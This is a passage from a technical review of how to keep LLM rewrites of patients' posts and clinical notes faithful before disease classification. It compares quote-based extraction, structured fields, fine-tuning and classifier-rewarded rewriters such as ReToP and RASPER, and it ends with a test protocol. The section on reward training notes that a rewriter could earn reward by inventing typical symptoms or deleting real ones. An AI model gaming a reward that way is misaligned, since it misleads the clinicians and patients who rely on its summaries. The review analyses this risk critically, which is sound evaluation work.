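Checking a rewrite fact by fact catches some omissions, but even the better method missed most of the omissions in Fox and colleagues' benchmark. Developers therefore also need pipelines that lose fewer facts.

### Keeping the source text

The simplest remedy is to keep the original text alongside the rewrite, so that any symptom the rewriter drops is still in the original, but this doesn't keep out invented symptoms. Storing the originals also gives developers real text to mix in when they retrain a model.

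Instead of joining the two texts, a developer can run the classifier on each one separately and average the two predictions, as Lovon-Melgarejo, Damase-Michel and colleagues (2026), in *ReToP*, do:

p = α × p(rewrite) + (1 − α) × p(source)

Suppose the classifier puts the chance of severe illness at 20% from the post and at 80% from a rewrite with invented chest pain. With α at 0.5, the average is 50%, which is still misleading. But the gap between 20% and 80% is a useful warning, and the developer could have a person review such posts.

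### Making the model quote its source

Having a model select existing text instead of writing its own prevents it from inventing text. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of British hospital guidelines and asked a model which lines answered a clinician's question. Ordinary software then copied out those lines. Three clinicians reviewed the answers to 96 questions and found no major omissions, although 6% of the answers included a lot of unnecessary material. When the researchers told the model to copy only the smallest safe set of sentences, 17% of the answers had a major omission. Length probably explains much of the difference, since the line-number answers averaged 109 words and the minimal ones 45.

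Software could number the sentences of a patient's post in the same way. A summary made only of selected sentences could not contain an invented symptom, but it could still omit a real one. A real sentence can also mislead out of context, for example if the model selects "I had chest pain" but not "that was two years ago". Selecting sentences also doesn't correct spelling, and it barely shortens a post of only five sentences.

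Entity extraction gives a shorter result, and the developer can require a quote for each item. Software can easily check that the quoted words occur in the post, which blocks most invented entities. Matching the words doesn't show whether the patient was denying the symptom or describing a relative's.

In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested a system that also checks the meaning of each quote. It looks for six possible signs of bowel cancer, such as rectal bleeding and weight loss, and for a family history of the disease. One model proposes an answer and a quote for each finding. Software checks that the quote is in the note, and an LLM judge checks that it concerns this patient, describes a current problem and supports the finding. If a check fails, another model corrects the answer. Only 1.5% of answers were still unresolved after five rounds and went to a person. The system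 also checks negative answers by searching the note for mentions the first model may have missed.

On 578 notes about patients aged 18 to 49 in Dallas, precision rose from 76.4% with a single model to 84.9% with VERGE. The researchers stress that VERGE didn't detect fewer real findings, which seems right, but the single model had detected only 70.5% of them. VERGE detected about 70%, judging by its precision, its correlation with the clinician's labels (0.730) and the number of positive cases (702), so its search for missed mentions brought no overall gain.

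A genuine quote may also support only part of a statement. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer questions from American heart and diabetes guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quote. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Most of the others had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the supported share rose to 85.1%, so many of these claims were probably correct but poorly documented. A patient's record could have the same problem if it listed constant diarrhoea but quoted only the word "diarrhoea".

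Facts that the text only implies are harder still. *Leveraging Large Language Models and Survival Analysis for Early Prediction of Chemotherapy* (Shahid, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule-based search with language models on 750 items from cancer notes. The rule-based search returned nothing false but found only 83.8% of the items. Mistral 7B found 92.0%, but about 19% of what it returned was wrong.

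For a later task, the team added a second model to catch false reports, but 46 of 225 reports that a cancer had progressed were still wrong. Most of the errors were assumptions the model made from other details in the note. The team used outcomes extracted this way as labels for a model that predicts whether chemotherapy will fail, which may therefore have learned from some of the errors.

A strict quoting rule would stop a model from listing diabetes when a patient mentions only metformin. That is probably the right result for a disease classifier, as long as the list includes metformin.

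### Recording who, when and how certain

In a bare list, "no fever", "fever last month" and "my son has a fever" can become the same item, but extra fields keep them apart. VERGE, for example, records who has the symptom and whether the note affirms or denies it. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a checker that stores each fact as an entity, an attribute, a value and a time, because "metoprolol" without "50 mg daily" loses part of its clinical meaning.

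Part of such a record for the post about the 65-year-old mother might look like this:

| Item | Who | Status | Timing or detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea | Mother | Present | At times |
| Vomiting | Mother | Tendency only | Now |
| Laxative | Mother | Has taken it | Helps her go to the toilet |
| Concor 5 | Mother | Takes it | Writer appears to say it is for diabetes |

A full record would also quote the Arabic words behind each entry, so that a reader could see that the last line is ambiguous.

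A field for certainty gives the model a place to record hedges. Clinicians can also lose hedges when they write notes. Fox and colleagues found that "i think you've got a little contusion" in a consultation had become a definite diagnosis in the clinician's note.

*Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval* used a formal grammar to force Llama 2's output into a valid format, because the model often left out brackets. This makes the record readable by other software, but its fields can still contain errors.

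It seems especially hard to record consistently whether a patient denied something or never mentioned it. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, used three differently worded prompts to extract 17 items from hospital discharge summaries, each marked "yes", "no" or "not documented". Of the disagreements between prompts, 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". Merging "no" with "not documented" would remove most of the disagreement, but a classifier could then no longer learn from a patient's denial of chest pain. It would be better to allow "no" only when the model can quote the denial.

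There is little direct evidence that such fields make a disease classifier more accurate. The argument for them is that a classifier can't use a distinction the rewriter has removed.

### Training a model to extract facts

Training can reduce errors greatly on a narrow task. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025) used notes that medical students wrote in an American licensing exam. The exam had ten cases, each with a list of features to look for, such as "no relief with asthma inhaler".

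The team trained Mistral Nemo, an open model, in two phases. It first learned from notes paired with the correct features. It then extracted features itself, and software compared them with experts' annotations. Extracted features with no matching annotation counted as hallucinated, and annotations with no matching extracted feature counted as missing. The training penalised errors more when the model was confident, and weighted missing features (0.5) more heavily than hallucinated ones (0.2).

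| Model | Hallucinated features | Missing features |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with 4 to 6 examples in the prompt | 3,081 | 6,376 |
| First phase only, 100 training notes | 465 | 957 |
| Both phases, 700 training notes | 311 | 708 |

These counts come from 1,839 test notes with 20,360 annotated features. The final model had 89.9% fewer hallucinations and 88.9% fewer missing features than the untrained model. But the first phase alone, with 100 notes, had already cut both by about 85%. The second phase seems to help, since it raised the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.973 with the number of training notes still at 100.

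The untrained model was also a weak baseline. DeBERTa, a trained BERT-family model, had already scored 0.958 on this task, and the new model scored 0.973 on the most similar measure.

Every model's output had to pass a check that the extracted words were in the note, so most of the "hallucinations" were probably real text matched to the wrong feature. In one case, the model extracted "tylenol did not help" as evidence about the asthma inhaler. Others were annotation errors, such as when a student mentioned breathlessness twice and the experts marked it once.

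The method needs a list of features to look for, and the training and test notes covered the same ten cases. A clinic sorting only messages about chest pain could write such a list and annotate a hundred messages, but a forum where people write about anything could not.

### Training the rewriter on the classifier's results

ReToP and a newer system, RASPER, use the classifier's predictions to train the rewriter.

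ReToP works with hospital records that software has turned into text, line by line, from tables of diagnoses, test results and prescriptions. The rewriter first learns from shortened records that a classifier found useful. It then produces eight candidate rewrites for each patient, and the classifier reads each one. If pⱼ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct outcome after reading rewrite j, that rewrite's score is

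exp(pⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(pₖ/τ)

where the sum covers all the candidates and τ controls how strongly the score favours the best ones. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and τ at 0.1, the scores are about 95% and 5%. Training then makes the rewriter more likely to produce the high-scoring version.

ReToP's largest gain was in predicting whether a patient would die during the next hospital visit. Its AUROC was 0.719, compared with 0.584 with rewrites from an untrained language model and 0.580 when the classifier ModernBERT read the original records. But an older medical classifier reached 0.642 on the original records, and the test set contained only about 58 deaths. For readmission and length of stay, ReToP scored 1.1 and 0.2 points higher than ModernBERT did on the original records, differences of no more than about the margin of error. When Lovon-Melgarejo and colleagues varied α,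 predictions for these two tasks were best with α at 0, a setting that ignores the rewrite.

Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026), in *RASPER*, trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to summarise real discharge notes. It first learned to imitate summaries by GPT-5.4 mini. A predictor then read its summaries together with the patient's diagnosis, drug and procedure codes, and the summariser received a reward:

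reward = average of the patient's five lowest earlier losses − current loss

For a yes-or-no outcome, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the predictor gives to the correct outcome, so a higher probability means a smaller loss. Suppose the five lowest losses from a patient's earlier summaries average 0.40. If a new summary leads the predictor to give the correct outcome a 75% chance, the loss is 0.29 and the reward is +0.11. At 60%, the loss is 0.51 and the reward is −0.11. Comparing each patient with their own earlier results keeps the reward from depending mainly on how hard that patient is to predict.

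| Notes given to the predictor | Readmission AUROC, MIMIC-III | Readmission AUROC, MIMIC-IV | Medication F1, MIMIC-III | Medication F1, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.674 | 0.691 | 0.298 | 0.363 |
| Fixed summaries by GPT-5.4 mini | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.309 | 0.371 |
| Gemma summaries before the reward | 0.684 | 0.701 | 0.305 | 0.367 |
| Gemma summaries after the reward | 0.704 | 0.725 | 0.326 | 0.388 |

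Averaged over four runs, training on the reward gave a consistent gain of about 1.5 to 1.7 points over the fixed summaries on every measure. But the team split its patients only into training and test sets, with no validation set for choosing the best-performing settings, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

The main objection is that neither reward depends on whether the rewrite is true. A rewriter whose predictions of severe illness are usually right can earn a reward by adding a typical symptom of that illness or by deleting a real symptom that suggests otherwise. RASPER's training discourages the summariser from moving far from its earlier style, but it never compares the summary with the note. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues didn't test faithfulness, and warn that the summaries may omit relevant information or introduce inaccuracies.

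The ReToP team checked this in 15 patients whose outcome the system had predicted correctly. Reviewers called 73% of the rewrites faithful before training on the classifier's results and 71% afterwards, while the share they called unfaithful rose from 0% to 7%. The sample is too small to show much. The expert also thought nearly half of the final rewrites lacked features likely to support a clinical decision, so a rewrite tuned for a classifier may be a poor text to show a doctor.

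A safer design, which neither team tried, would reward a model for choosing which of the patient's sentences to keep. The model could still omit a symptom but could not invent one. All such training needs many labelled cases. The smaller of RASPER's two datasets had records of 7,537 patients, far more than most teams working with patients' posts are likely to have.

### Skipping the rewrite

A developer can also give the original post to a better classifier. ModernBERT accepts up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times as many as BERT, so even a very long message fits. In the ReToP experiments, it predicted readmission better from the original records than from any fixed rewrite (0.710, against 0.692 for the best rewrite), and the same was true for length of stay (0.804 against 0.795). It predicted deaths better from several of the fixed rewrites than from the original records.

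A larger model does not necessarily perform better. Llama 3 has eight billion parameters and ModernBERT has 149 million, yet Llama 3 scored only 0.649 for readmission on the original records. In the RASPER experiments, fixed summaries beat the original notes on both tasks. Discharge notes are long and repetitive, so this is weak evidence that rewriting a short post would help.

Another option is to have a large language model assign the label directly. A pipeline with a rewriter already runs such a model on every post, so this adds little computation. The Reddit experiment on depression suggests that this works better for recognising an illness than for grading its severity, so a sensible comparison would also include a trained classifier.

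### A test protocol for a classifier of patients' posts

The following test would show whether a rewriter helps a particular classifier, and which patients it harms.

1. **Label the original posts.** Annotators should not see the rewrites. Put all of one patient's posts in the same set, and use a separate validation set to choose settings. For accuracy near 75%, about 1,800 test posts give a margin of error of two percentage points.

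2. **Train three classifiers.** Use the source text for one, the rewrite for another and both for the third, with the same model, labels and settings. Make sure the combined text fits within the length limit. Add a large language model that labels the original posts directly.

3. **Repeat each training run.** Ten runs with different random starts would show how much the score varies by chance. Report the average and the spread, not the best run. If the final system will use a vote of several classifiers, compare it with a vote of equally many trained on the source text.

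4. **Test every classifier on raw posts.** For the one trained on both texts, leave the space for the rewrite empty. This shows what would happen if the rewriter were unavailable. Then test each classifier on the kind of text it was trained on, which shows how the normal pipeline performs. Compare the classifiers on the same posts, and count the posts that only one of them gets right.

5. **Report urgent symptoms separately for each class.** Before the test, a clinician should list the symptoms that must not disappear. For each one, find the original posts that state it and count how many rewrites keep it, in severe and mild cases separately. Count insertions too. If 54 of 60 rewrites keep a symptom, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. Also report the share of severe cases that each classifier finds.

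6. **Record the rewriter's exact version, prompt and settings.** Murin kept the prompt the same and switched between two sizes of GPT-5.4, which changed the main reason for admission on 46% to 48% of discharge summaries. Rewording the prompt changed it on about 12% with the larger model and on 26% to 32% with the smaller one. Any change to the model or prompt is therefore a reason to rewrite a stored set of posts again and repeat the symptom counts before patients' messages go through the new version.
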